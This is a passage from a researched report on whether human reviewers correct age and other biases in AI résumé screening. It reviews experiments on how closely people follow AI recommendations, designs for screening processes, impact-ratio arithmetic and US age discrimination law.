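The figure also comes from an online panel rather than from recruiters, although the headline of Norton (2026) is *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) uses the more accurate term "people".

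These participants lost nothing by following the AI. The four qualified men were about equally good, so they could use its recommendation as a tie-breaker, and the researchers paid everyone the same whatever they chose. The experiment can't show whether people would follow an AI that rejected a much better applicant, but near ties are common in real screening.

Participants also had little chance of spotting the bias. When an AI recommends two White men out of five applicants, the choice may look reasonable, and the pattern emerges only over many vacancies. Similarly, a recruiter who sees a shortlist of three people in their thirties would struggle to tell whether the AI marked older applicants down or those three were the best.

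Four minutes for five CVs is a realistic pace, but it may have made people rely on the AI more than they would have with more time. The team's 2026 follow-up, *Resume Screening, Fast and Slow*, examines how AI recommendations influence human decisions.

### Does a bias test help?

Wilson and colleagues also looked at whether taking an implicit association test makes people choose more fairly. The test times people as they sort words and pictures, to measure how strongly they associate, for example, White people with high status. Some employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. About half the participants took the test before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards.

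Participants who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job, such as Black applicants for high-status jobs. The evidence for this is weak because, although the overall pattern was statistically significant, none of the individual comparisons was. The paper also reports that taking the test first had no significant effect on how closely participants followed the AI. The test may have made them think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the recommendations.

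Being sceptical of the AI didn't fully protect participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other group. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

### Ignoring the AI without correcting it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The human resources half chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

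The job applicants were real people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers. For each of 12 pairs, recruiters saw both applicants' gender, age band, nationality, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right, so, unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, they had a reason to choose well.

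A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI without that information. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the two AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair. They didn't follow either one much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants picked that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This looks more like algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, than automation bias.

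The discriminatory AI still affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, giving a woman about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory AI. Participants mostly ignored the AI, but their initial preference was so slight that a small influence was enough to reverse it. The discriminatory AI also made them less likely to choose Italians.

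The fair AI had limits too. It didn't remove German participants' bias against Italians, although it took no account of nationality itself.

Before making any choices, the participants said what kind of applicant they preferred. These preferences predicted their choices about as well with either AI as without one, so the AI's bias added to theirs rather than replacing it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper by the same team, concludes that people overrode the fair AI partly to favour applicants who matched their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published the research, says that human oversight alone can't be relied on to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

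However, the preferences behind these overrides were weak. In the group without AI, the facts about the applicants explained only about 3% of the variation in whom people chose. Many of the decisions must therefore have been close to guesses, and an override based on a guess doesn't correct a biased AI.

The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study followed the AI far less than the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study did. Differences in study design may help explain this. The professionals had to state their preferences first and saw them displayed back, they had money at stake, and the applicants in each pair differed in obvious ways. A recruiter with a stack of similar CVs and little time may therefore follow the AI more than a manager with firm ideas about the right person.

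### What the European experiment found about age

For the hiring task, the "fair" AI gave its highest age grades to applicants aged 18 to 34, while the discriminatory AI gave its highest to those aged 35 to 54. The fair AI gave age less weight, but an employer who chose it to protect women and foreigners would still have got a tool that favored the youngest applicants. Both AIs learned from the adding-up test, so their age grades may reflect who added fastest and might not carry over to other work.

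The professionals didn't favour older applicants either. Sixty-three percent said they preferred the middle age group, and only 1% said they preferred the oldest. The oldest group is over 46 in the report's text but 55 to 65 in the questionnaire.

Their choices were much less lopsided than their answers. Without AI, moving an applicant up one age band lowered the chance of being chosen by about 1.3 percentage points. The bankers showed no age bias, so the penalty came from the human resources workers. This penalty is far smaller than the gaps other experiments have found among human reviewers, perhaps because these participants knew they were hiring for a short arithmetic task.

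Participants' stated age preferences helped predict whom they picked, and the researchers found no clear sign that either AI strengthened or weakened this link. This is the most direct evidence on age from these experiments, and it suggests that people apply their own age preferences with or without an AI. The experiment can't show whether they would correct an AI's age bias, because it didn't include an age-blind AI for comparison.

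### Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they can see how the AI reached its recommendation. The study used 752 people playing hiring managers and didn't measure age or discrimination.

Each invented applicant had a rating from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right decision from all three ratings, giving the most weight to personality fit. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 applicants. For each applicant, they made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned a small bonus every time they were right.

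In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not, which gave them a good reason to override its recommendation. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, and the rest saw a long version.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
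| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. Their extra information then helped them less. Neither shortening the reasoning nor requiring people to decide alone first solved the problem.

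"Crowds out" is a strong term for this result, because people who saw the reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the gain. Part of the shortfall also arose because they started out slightly more accurate. In the first 20 rounds, the AI had the same information as the participants and used it better, and its reasoning persuaded them to follow it. The experiment shows fairly clearly that reasoning makes an AI more persuasive, but the harm to people's decisions was modest.

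An AI that has learned to score younger people higher could justify an older applicant's low score with a seemingly legitimate reason, such as a lack of recent experience, and a reviewer might find this convincing. Chen and colleagues didn't test misleading reasons of this kind.

An explanation that shows the bias may not be enough either. Gaudeul and colleagues' discriminatory AI gave a separate grade for each characteristic, so participants could see it mark someone down for being a woman, but they followed it as often as they followed the fair AI. Every participant who had an AI saw these explanations, so we can't tell whether people would have done even worse without them.

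Explanations that deal specifically with fairness may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that they made parole decisions fairer. Parole and recruitment are very different, so employers would need to test such explanations on hiring before relying on them.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters tend to believe that they make the decisions themselves. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in recruitment. Most said that they made the final decisions and that AI did only low-level work.

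Recruiters' descriptions of their work suggest that some follow the AI's recommendations without checking them. One recruiter called her AI tool "basically like a filter" and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the AI did only what she told it to.

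The AI also influenced decisions that people made themselves. The study's interviewees used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews for the hiring manager. One said that colleagues very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out an older applicant's best answer, a manager who reads only the summary won't know there is anything to correct.

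An unchecked filter can reject people for trivial reasons. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested how several small, older language models scored CVs that presented the same facts with different wording or layout. The model that best identified stronger applicants still reversed 30% of its comparisons when only the presentation changed. A recruiter could catch some of these errors, but only by reading the rejected CVs.

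The reviewers who were interviewed kept some decisions for themselves but often made them by instinct. They had grown suspicious of polished CVs that applicants might have written with AI, and some had gone back to gut feeling and "vibe checks". Several thought AI couldn't judge whether someone would fit the company's culture. One of them admitted that judging cultural fit left a lot of room for bias.

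This is worrying for older applicants, because a recruiter with a young team may feel that a 58-year-old wouldn't fit in. Personality fit was useful information in Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment because the researchers made it part of the formula. A real recruiter's sense of fit isn't guaranteed to be useful, and it can disguise a preference about age.

AI can also correct a recruiter. One recruiter said in an interview that she had not wanted to hire a candidate because someone on her team already knew the woman. The recruiter changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the woman and the woman did well in a take-home test.

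Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of their interviewees, so the sample may not be typical. They also didn't observe any hiring decisions or ask specifically about age. But Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment supports Surati and colleagues' main point. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't, so an employer can't learn how much an AI influences the people who use it by asking them.

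### Are overrides any good?

Encouraging reviewers to override more often could make decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could see the test's recommendations but were free to hire someone else. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overrode more of the test's recommendations made worse hires, judged by how long the hires stayed.

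If managers had overridden the test mainly because they knew something the test didn't measure, those who overrode it most should have made hires at least as good as other managers did. The result suggests that many overrides came from bias or mistakes, though it doesn't show that every override was bad. The study wasn't about age discrimination, and a test from before 2018 is very different from a language model that reads CVs.

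Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Recruiters with an AI hired people who did about 60 sums on average, hardly more than the 59 for recruiters without one. If the recruiters with an AI had always followed it, the average would have been 61 with the fair AI and 65 with the discriminatory one. The last two figures probably overstate how well the AIs choose, because each AI was rating the same applicants whose results it had learned from.

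At least on these figures, the AI that was biased against women was the better predictor, so an employer who judged overrides only by the quality of the people hired would have pushed recruiters towards following it. Employers need to look at both the quality of the hires and who gets turned away.

Recruiters filling real vacancies improved on the AI's gender balance in Kaya and Bogers's study of a Danish job portal, and apparently on its choice of applicants in Aka and colleagues' experiment with a junior developer job. Neither study shows that reviewers help people over 40.

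The difference may be partly due to what the reviewers knew. Gaudeul and colleagues' recruiters saw a handful of facts about each person, and the AI already had nearly all of them, so the recruiters had little to add except their own preferences. The recruiters for the developer job could watch a recording of the whole interview. Chen, Gao and Liang's participants had a fact that the AI lacked and made much better decisions because of it.

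### When review protects older applicants

Human review can reduce an AI's age bias if reviewers have relevant information that the AI lacks and don't share its bias. If only one of these conditions holds, review helps much less, as a hypothetical example illustrates.

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for jobs, and 400 in each group are suitable. The AI recommends all 400 suitable younger applicants but only 280 of the suitable older ones, an impact ratio of 0.70. It rejects all unsuitable applicants. Reviewers then look at the rejections and can reverse them.

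| What reviewers do | Younger selected | Older selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the AI | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| Reverse a tenth of rejections at random | 460 | 352 | 0.77 |
| Spot half the AI's mistakes and reverse them all | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |
| Spot half the AI's mistakes but reverse only two-fifths of those | 400 | 304 | 0.76 |

The reviewers in the second row have neither age bias nor useful information. They raise the ratio a little, but only about 12 of the 72 older applicants they bring back are suitable. The reviewers in the last row know as much as those in the third, but their doubts about older people stop them from acting on most of what they know, and the ratio stays below four-fifths.

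Information helps a reviewer correct the AI's recommendation only if it is about the job. A manager who knows that the work involves calming angry customers may see the value of an applicant's 20 years in a complaints department, even if the AI gave no credit for it. Knowing that everyone else on the team is under 35 gives the manager no good reason to override the recommendation.

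## How should the work be divided between AI and reviewers?

When AI screening filters applicants before reviewers choose among them, the age gap at one stage multiplies the gap at the other. Closing the gap at the AI stage helps older applicants only to the extent that reviewers' criteria differ from the AI's. Most of the other ways to improve a combined process take reviewers' time, and researchers have tested few of them for their effect on age gaps.

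### How two gaps multiply

Suppose 2,000 younger and 2,000 older people apply to a firm. The AI passes 800 of the younger applicants and 600 of the older ones. Reviewers read the applications that passed and invite 200 younger and 120 older people to interviews.

| Stage | Younger | Older | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI passes | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Reviewers invite | 200 of 800 (25%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0.80 |
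| Whole process | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 0.60 |

An applicant's chance of an interview is the chance of passing the AI multiplied by the chance that reviewers then send an invitation. Dividing the older group's chance by the younger group's gives:

overall impact ratio = AI-stage ratio × reviewer-stage ratio

Multiplying the ratios from each stage gives the overall ratio, in this case 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. This works for any number of stages, as long as each ratio counts only the people who reached that stage. Two stages with ratios of 0.85 each satisfy the four-fifths rule separately, but their combined ratio is only 0.72. An employer that checks its software and its reviewers separately can therefore miss a large overall gap, although it may also be legally liable for a single stage.

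The reviewers in this example never see 1,400 of the older applicants. To raise the overall ratio to 0.80 without changing the AI, they would have to invite 160 of the 600 older applicants they do see. That is 26.7%, compared with 25% of the younger ones, so equal treatment by reviewers would not be enough. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022), which is mainly about race and gender, argues for fixing the screening stage because later stages can help only the people who reach them.

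### Why equal pass rates at the AI stage may not help

If the firm changes the AI to pass the 700 highest-scoring people in each group, the ratio at that stage rises from 0.75 to 1, but the effect on interviews depends on how reviewers choose.

| Process | AI passes (younger, older) | Reviewers invite (younger, older) | Overall impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 800, 600 | 200, 120 | 0.60 |
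| Equal AI stage, reviewers keep their old rates | 700, 700 | 175, 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal AI stage, reviewers apply the AI's old criteria | 700, 700 | 200, 120 | 0.60 |

Reviewers might keep their old rates of 25% and 20% if they judge something the AI doesn't measure, such as a work sample. The 100 older applicants the AI added are then as likely to get an interview as the other 600, so the improvement from screening carries over to interview selection.

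Reviewers who look for the same things as the AI will cancel the improvement. The 100 added older applicants have the lowest scores on the list, and the 100 younger applicants who lost their places had barely passed before. These reviewers would not have invited anyone from either group, so they invite the same 320 people as in the original process. Their own ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the firm might wrongly conclude that they have become more biased.

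Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) found this pattern for gender in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, but they did not test age. In their model, software shortlists equal numbers of men and women even though fewer women apply, a rule they call equal selection. A hiring manager then picks the people she rates highest, regardless of gender. The share of women hired depends on the correlation between the software's scores and the manager's, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. When women are 30% of applicants, they are 50% of those hired if the correlation is 0, but only 30% if it is 1.

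This happens because the software has to set a lower pass mark for women so that they fill half the shortlist. The shortlisted women therefore have lower scores on average than the men, and a manager with similar criteria will rate them lower too, even if she has no bias against women.

To find out where real employers fall between these extremes, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict from CVs which applicants the companies' screeners had passed, and another to predict which had passed the first interview. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43. It was 0.49 for finance jobs and 0.35 for legal and public relations jobs, probably because a CV shows technical skills more clearly than social ones.

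They then simulated equal selection for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who got through the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

Equal selection fell short of an even split, but it did not leave women worse off than men. If women are 31% of applicants and 41% of finalists, each woman has about one and a half times a man's chance of becoming a finalist. The correlation was also estimated from CVs alone, whereas the managers based their decisions partly on interviews. Their decisions may therefore have matched the screening less closely, and equal selection might work better than the simulation suggests.

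Salem and colleagues similarly criticize software vendors that apply the four-fifths rule at the screening stage. Meeting the rule doesn't change how employers perceive the added applicants, so it can set those applicants up to fail later.

### A screening algorithm that complements reviewers

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a complementary screening algorithm, which keeps the equal shortlist but changes who is on it. One model scores applicants as before, and a second predicts how highly the hiring manager would rate them. The algorithm selects applicants with high screening scores while keeping the manager's predicted ratings of the men and the women as similar as possible. For example, it may pass over a woman who narrowly missed the pass mark and choose one with a slightly lower score whom the manager would probably rate higher.

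Suppose reviewers in the worked example value experience with difficult customers, which the AI barely counts. To fill the 100 extra places, such an algorithm would search beyond the next 100 older applicants by score for those who have that experience, because they could compete with the younger applicants when reviewers choose.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis compared seven ways of shortlisting in simulations based on the technology companies' records. The complementary algorithm consistently produced the highest share of women among those hired, with little loss in the expected quality of hires. Rules that required equal pass rates or equal error rates barely helped. The women in these records already passed screening more often than the men, and the models were about equally accurate for both. Such rules might help older applicants more if screening already puts them at a disadvantage.

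These results are a reason to try the algorithm, but they don't show that it works in practice. The researchers had to invent figures for how good each applicant really was, and they used a model in place of the hiring managers. They also assumed that managers would not react to the new shortlists, for example by doubting that the women on them had earned their places.

Their theory also predicts better hires when software and managers agree less, provided the accuracy of each stays the same. A second opinion that nearly always matches the first adds little information. An employer choosing between two equally accurate tools should therefore buy the one that agrees less with its managers, even though managers often expect AI to copy their judgement.

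How often the software agrees with managers depends partly on what it is trained on. A model trained on managers' past decisions will agree with them by design, so equalising its shortlist achieves the least. Job performance is the right thing to predict, but a model trained on it may still happen to agree with managers. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest combining the two with a version of the adversarial method that Harris used against age bias. In their version, a second model would try to predict the manager's rating instead of the applicant's age group.

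Reviewers' preference for younger people makes the complementary algorithm harder to use for reducing age disparities. A model that predicts their ratings would learn this preference. It might then fill the places meant for older applicants with those whose CVs look young, which wouldn't help a 60-year-old with a conventional long career. The employer would also need to know every applicant's age group.

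*Hiring As Exploration* describes another way to find people whom ordinary screening misses. Its algorithm gives extra credit to applicants who might be very good but are hard to predict, often because the firm has seen few people like them. In data from a Fortune 500 firm, the applicants it selected for interviews were more likely to be hired, and more demographically diverse, than those the firm had picked. A firm that has rarely hired older people may be equally uncertain about them, though this result is not evidence about age.

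### Seven design choices compared

An employer that can't retrain its software can still change how applications reach reviewers and what reviewers do with them.

| Design choice | Stage it affects | Evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge before seeing the AI score | Reviewers | Experiments outside hiring | Reviewers can't use the score to save time |
| Re-examine rejections | AI | No direct test on age | Extra reading |
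| Lengthen the shortlist | AI | Mostly arithmetic | Extra reading |
| Randomise the order | Both | Simulation; experiment on race and gender | Loses the AI's ranking |
| Hide age cues | Both | Some direct evidence on age | Hides relevant experience |
| Structure the criteria | Reviewers | Experiment on gender | Preparation |
| Give reviewers more time | Reviewers | Interviews with recruiters | Wages |

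### Judging before seeing the AI score

Reviewers who form their own opinion first still move a long way towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate alone and then another with AI advice. On average, they moved about half the distance to the AI's answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people making forecasts moved roughly 40% to 65% of the way towards an AI's advice, depending on the type of AI and how the movement was calculated. They moved about as far towards a human expert's advice.

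If a reviewer gives an older applicant a high enough score before seeing a low AI score, the applicant can still pass even after the reviewer moves halfway toward the AI's score. A reviewer who sees the low AI score first might not read the application closely enough to give a high score.

People seem less likely to defer to AI when they are confident in their own judgment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when a person's first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. That analysis covered only 27 people and did not involve hiring, but it suggests that having reviewers judge first will help less if they are rushed or unsure what they are looking for.

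A firm that records reviewers' judgements before and after they see the AI's advice can measure how the advice changed them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that showed AI advice only after a first choice for this reason. An employer could check whether reviewers lower their scores after seeing the advice more often for older applicants than for younger ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others.

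Having reviewers judge first does not help the 1,400 older applicants in the worked example whom reviewers never see. It is also a poor safeguard if the reviewers are more biased against older people than the AI is, because it gives the reviewers' preferences more weight.

### Re-examining rejected applications

Rereading rejections can reach those 1,400 people, but it doesn't automatically narrow the gap. Suppose reviewers reread 200 near misses from each age group and invite people at their usual rates, 25% of the younger group and 20% of the older. That adds 50 younger and 40 older people, for totals of 250 and 160. The overall ratio rises only from 0.60 to 0.64.

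The ratio improves more if the AI has been scoring older people too low, because their near misses should then include more strong applicants. If reviewers find 40 older people and 10 younger people worth inviting, the totals are 160 older and 210 younger, and the ratio is 0.76. This works only if the reviewers recognise good older applicants.

Rereading all 2,600 rejected applications at one minute each would take 43 hours, while rereading only the 400 that scored just below the pass mark would take less than seven. Salem and colleagues suggest banding, which treats applicants as equal when their scores are too close to separate reliably. An employer could send everyone in a band around the pass mark to reviewers.

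Reviewers can also look for candidates the AI didn't choose, without rereading the applications it rejected. On the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, recruiters could see the AI's list and then search for more candidates themselves.

### Making the shortlist longer

A lower pass mark narrows the gap at the AI stage even if nobody's score changes. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve, and older applicants score about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average. The table shows how the pass mark affects the ratio.

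| Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 49% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.89 |

Real screening is often fairly strict. At the technology companies in Parasurama and Ipeirotis's data, the average job attracted 233 applicants, and 36 passed the initial screening.

A longer list helps older applicants only if reviewers use different criteria from the AI. If they apply a stricter pass mark to the same qualities, 10% of younger and 6% of older applicants still get interviews, however many people the AI passes. In the worked example, passing 60% of younger and 49% of older applicants would also give reviewers nearly 800 more applications to read, about 13 hours' work at one minute each. If the firm doesn't provide those hours, reviewers will have less time for each person and may rely more on the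 AI's score.

### The order of presentation

Reviewers may never reach the applications at the end of a list. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on a four-month collaboration with a large European company, where human resources staff chose how to sort the applications, for example by surname. Some searches covered every application, and others only part of the list. The staff mainly wanted people who met the minimum requirements and aimed to spend one minute on each applicant.

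Alvarez and colleagues then simulated both kinds of search, without real applicants or data on age. In the main version, a reviewer picked six people from 120, at least half of them from a protected group. A reviewer who stopped after finding six good-enough people could miss the best applicant. This was more likely when the pool contained many strong applicants, because the reviewer filled the places sooner. Order mattered less when the reviewer selected a larger share of the pool.

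Some simulated reviewers also got tired, which made their scores more erratic or harsher as they went on. Two identical applicants could then get different scores because one was reviewed later. The reviewers still met the quota for the protected group, so checking group totals would not have revealed this unfairness. When strong applicants were scarce, an erratic reviewer who stopped early could choose better applicants than one who read everything.

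The size of the fatigue effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, which seem extreme. By the 101st application, the harsher simulated reviewer was deducting an average of half the scoring range. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the order of applications can matter than of how much it matters.

Alvarez and colleagues assumed that an applicant's position in the list was unrelated to membership in the protected group. Sorting by AI score breaks this assumption if older people score lower. In the worked example, the firm could pass 700 people from each group and then list all 1,400 by score. The 100 older applicants it had added would come last, and a reviewer who stopped early would never read about them.

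Shuffling the list separately for each reviewer breaks the link between age and position, and takes almost no effort to set up. But it discards any useful information in the AI's ranking. In the simulations, reviewers who stopped early chose better people when the list ran from strongest to weakest. Shuffling therefore makes most sense when reviewers will read the whole list.

Order can also matter because reviewers compare each applicant with the one before. Kessler, Low and Shan found that recruiters rated a candidate lower if they had just evaluated a white man. Their experiment concerned race and gender, and it isn't clear whether seeing a young applicant would similarly lower the rating of an older one who comes next. Shuffling the order would keep such an effect from falling on the same people every time, though it would not remove it.

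Language models that compare candidates in a list need similar care, because a candidate's position in the list can affect how the model rates them. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found severe position bias in a model trained on such lists in the ordinary way, and very little in a redesigned version.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked online participants to shortlist one or three people from lists of 10 or 20. They varied the order and whether candidates appeared to be European or non-European. Giving the two groups equally prominent places did not necessarily lead to equal shortlisting. This result is about ethnicity, but reviewers could also pass over an older applicant near the top of a list.

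### Hiding age cues at each stage

Hiding age from reviewers can't undo a gap that the AI has already created. In the worked example, it would raise the overall ratio to 0.75 at best. Hiding age only from the AI would raise the ratio to 0.80 at best, and only if no other age proxy revealed which applicants were older.

This choice has more direct evidence on age than the others. In the age-blind procedure that Neumark described, older applicants were as likely as younger ones to get interviews. Derous and Decoster found that deleting only the date of birth is much less effective.

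*Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) studied how hiding age affects the people who apply. In the online experiment, US participants played recruiters or candidates for a coding job. Every résumé showed education, favourite subject and the results of two questions from a coding test. Some also showed gender and whether the candidate was at least 45, the study's cutoff for older people.

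Both age groups were more willing to apply when the résumé hid these details. The people hired from blind résumés were no less skilled on average, and the share of older people among them was at least as high.

Rejection made older people less willing to apply again, and the drop was larger if the recruiter had not known their age. A candidate whose age was hidden can't blame prejudice as easily, so the rejection seems to reflect more on their ability. An employer that hides age but still rejects most older applicants may therefore get fewer of them next time. The candidates were playing for small payments, though, so people who need a job may not give up as easily.

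Hiding age also makes it harder for reviewers to correct the AI. If they can't tell how old anyone is, they won't notice if nearly everyone on the AI's list is under 35. The employer then has to store ages separately and use them to check the list.

### Structured criteria

Structured criteria define in advance what reviewers should score. The Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural science consultancy, used such criteria in an experiment on how order affects scores. About 150 online reviewers rated 80 real candidates' answers to four work-related challenges. The team anonymised the answers, grouped them by question and shuffled them for each reviewer.

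When reviewers score one question at a time, a first impression, including one about age, can't easily affect their other scores. Written answers also reveal less about age than a full CV does.

Comparing candidates side by side may also help. Collins's *Recruitment* describes a 2016 experiment by Bohnet and colleagues in which evaluators chose candidates for a maths task. Those who compared candidates directly put more weight on past performance, while those who saw one candidate at a time relied more on gender. Reviewers can make a similar comparison by reading all the candidates' answers to the same question together. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces reliance on age stereotypes.

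Structured review can backfire if reviewers use the same checklist as the AI, because their scores will agree more closely with the AI's and equalising the AI stage across age groups will achieve less. It is better to have reviewers score something the AI hasn't seen, such as a short work sample. Preparing and marking one takes effort, and some applicants will drop out when asked for more work.

### Reviewer time

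Almost all of these choices depend on reviewers having enough time. Recruiters interviewed for *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023) said they had limited time for each candidate, so they relied on intuition and shortcuts. Aka and colleagues consider such shortcuts unavoidable when a recruiter receives thousands of applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that human review is weak evidence that a safeguard exists unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

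Time pressure may also hurt some applicants more than others. Fabris, Rus and colleagues describe research on "attention discrimination", in which decision-makers in competitive selection tasks look less closely at people from negatively stereotyped groups. An older applicant with an unusual career would be especially likely to suffer, because a reviewer may need an extra minute to see why that career suits the job.

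In the worked example, about 70 hours of review would allow three minutes for each of the 1,400 applications that the AI passed, or just over one minute for each of the 4,000 applications if none were filtered out. As a compromise, reviewers could spend two minutes on each application that passed and three on each of the 400 near misses, which would take about 67 hours. If most of the age gap arises at the AI stage, reviewing near misses is probably the most useful way to spend the time. If it arises mainly among reviewers, showing them more older applicants will do little until the firm changes how they choose.

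## What does discrimination law require of a combined process?

US employers are responsible for unlawful age discrimination in hiring whether software or a person makes the decision. Federal law doesn't require them to use human reviewers, and having reviewers is not in itself a defence.

Federal protection against disparate impact is weaker for age than for race or sex, and in six states federal appeals courts don't let outside job applicants bring age-based disparate impact claims. The main lawsuit over AI screening, Mobley v. Workday, has not yet established whether the software harms older applicants. But federal law gives employers more freedom to correct an age gap than a race or sex gap.

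### Disparate impact under the federal age law

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 or over and covers private employers with at least 20 employees. It plainly forbids disparate treatment, such as the age limits that the EEOC said iTutorGroup had programmed into its software. The Supreme Court did not confirm that the Act also covers disparate impact until 2005, in Smith v. City of Jackson.

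The city of Jackson, Mississippi, gave police officers with less than five years' service bigger percentage raises than longer-serving officers. Most officers over 40 had served longer, so they gained less. The Supreme Court agreed that older workers could challenge a neutral policy because of its effects, but these officers lost. They hadn't identified a specific practice within the pay plan that caused the gap, and the city wanted to match what nearby employers paid junior officers, which was a reasonable motive unrelated to age.

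A claim about AI screening would follow the same steps. The applicant has to identify a specific practice, such as a cap on years of experience, and show that it significantly disadvantages older people. The employer can then argue that the practice is based on a "reasonable factor other than age". In Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the employer must prove this defence.

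The defence in the age law is still easier to meet than the one in Title VII, the law that covers race and sex. Under Title VII, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, it can lose if it refused an alternative that would have served it as well with a smaller disparity. The age law does not require employers to adopt such an alternative. If a vendor offers an equally accurate tool with a smaller age gap, an employer can keep the old one as long as using it is reasonable.

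In 2012 the EEOC issued a regulation listing considerations for judging whether a factor is reasonable, including whether the employer assessed its effect on older workers, whether managers were trained to apply it fairly, and how far the employer limited their discretion where age stereotypes might influence them. Under this regulation, a scored work sample would be easier to defend than an instruction to pick people who will fit in.

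An employer may also struggle to defend an AI score that it can't explain, because it can hardly prove that the factors behind an older applicant's low score were reasonable if it doesn't know what they were.

Combining software and reviewers can make it harder for applicants to identify a specific practice to challenge, especially if nobody records how much the AI score influenced each decision. Since 1991, Title VII has let people challenge a whole decision-making process if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis, but Congress did not add this exception to the age law.

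### Can job applicants sue?

Two federal appeals courts have ruled that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by outside applicants. Both cases involved upper limits on applicants' experience, which screening software could easily apply.

Richard Villarreal was 49 when he applied for a sales job at R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company. In its screening guidelines, the company told reviewers to favour people two to three years out of college and avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against his disparate-impact claim in 2016. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied to the medical company CareFusion for a job limited to people with three to seven years' experience. The company hired a 29-year-old. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin,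 ruled against Kleber's disparate-impact claim in 2019. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

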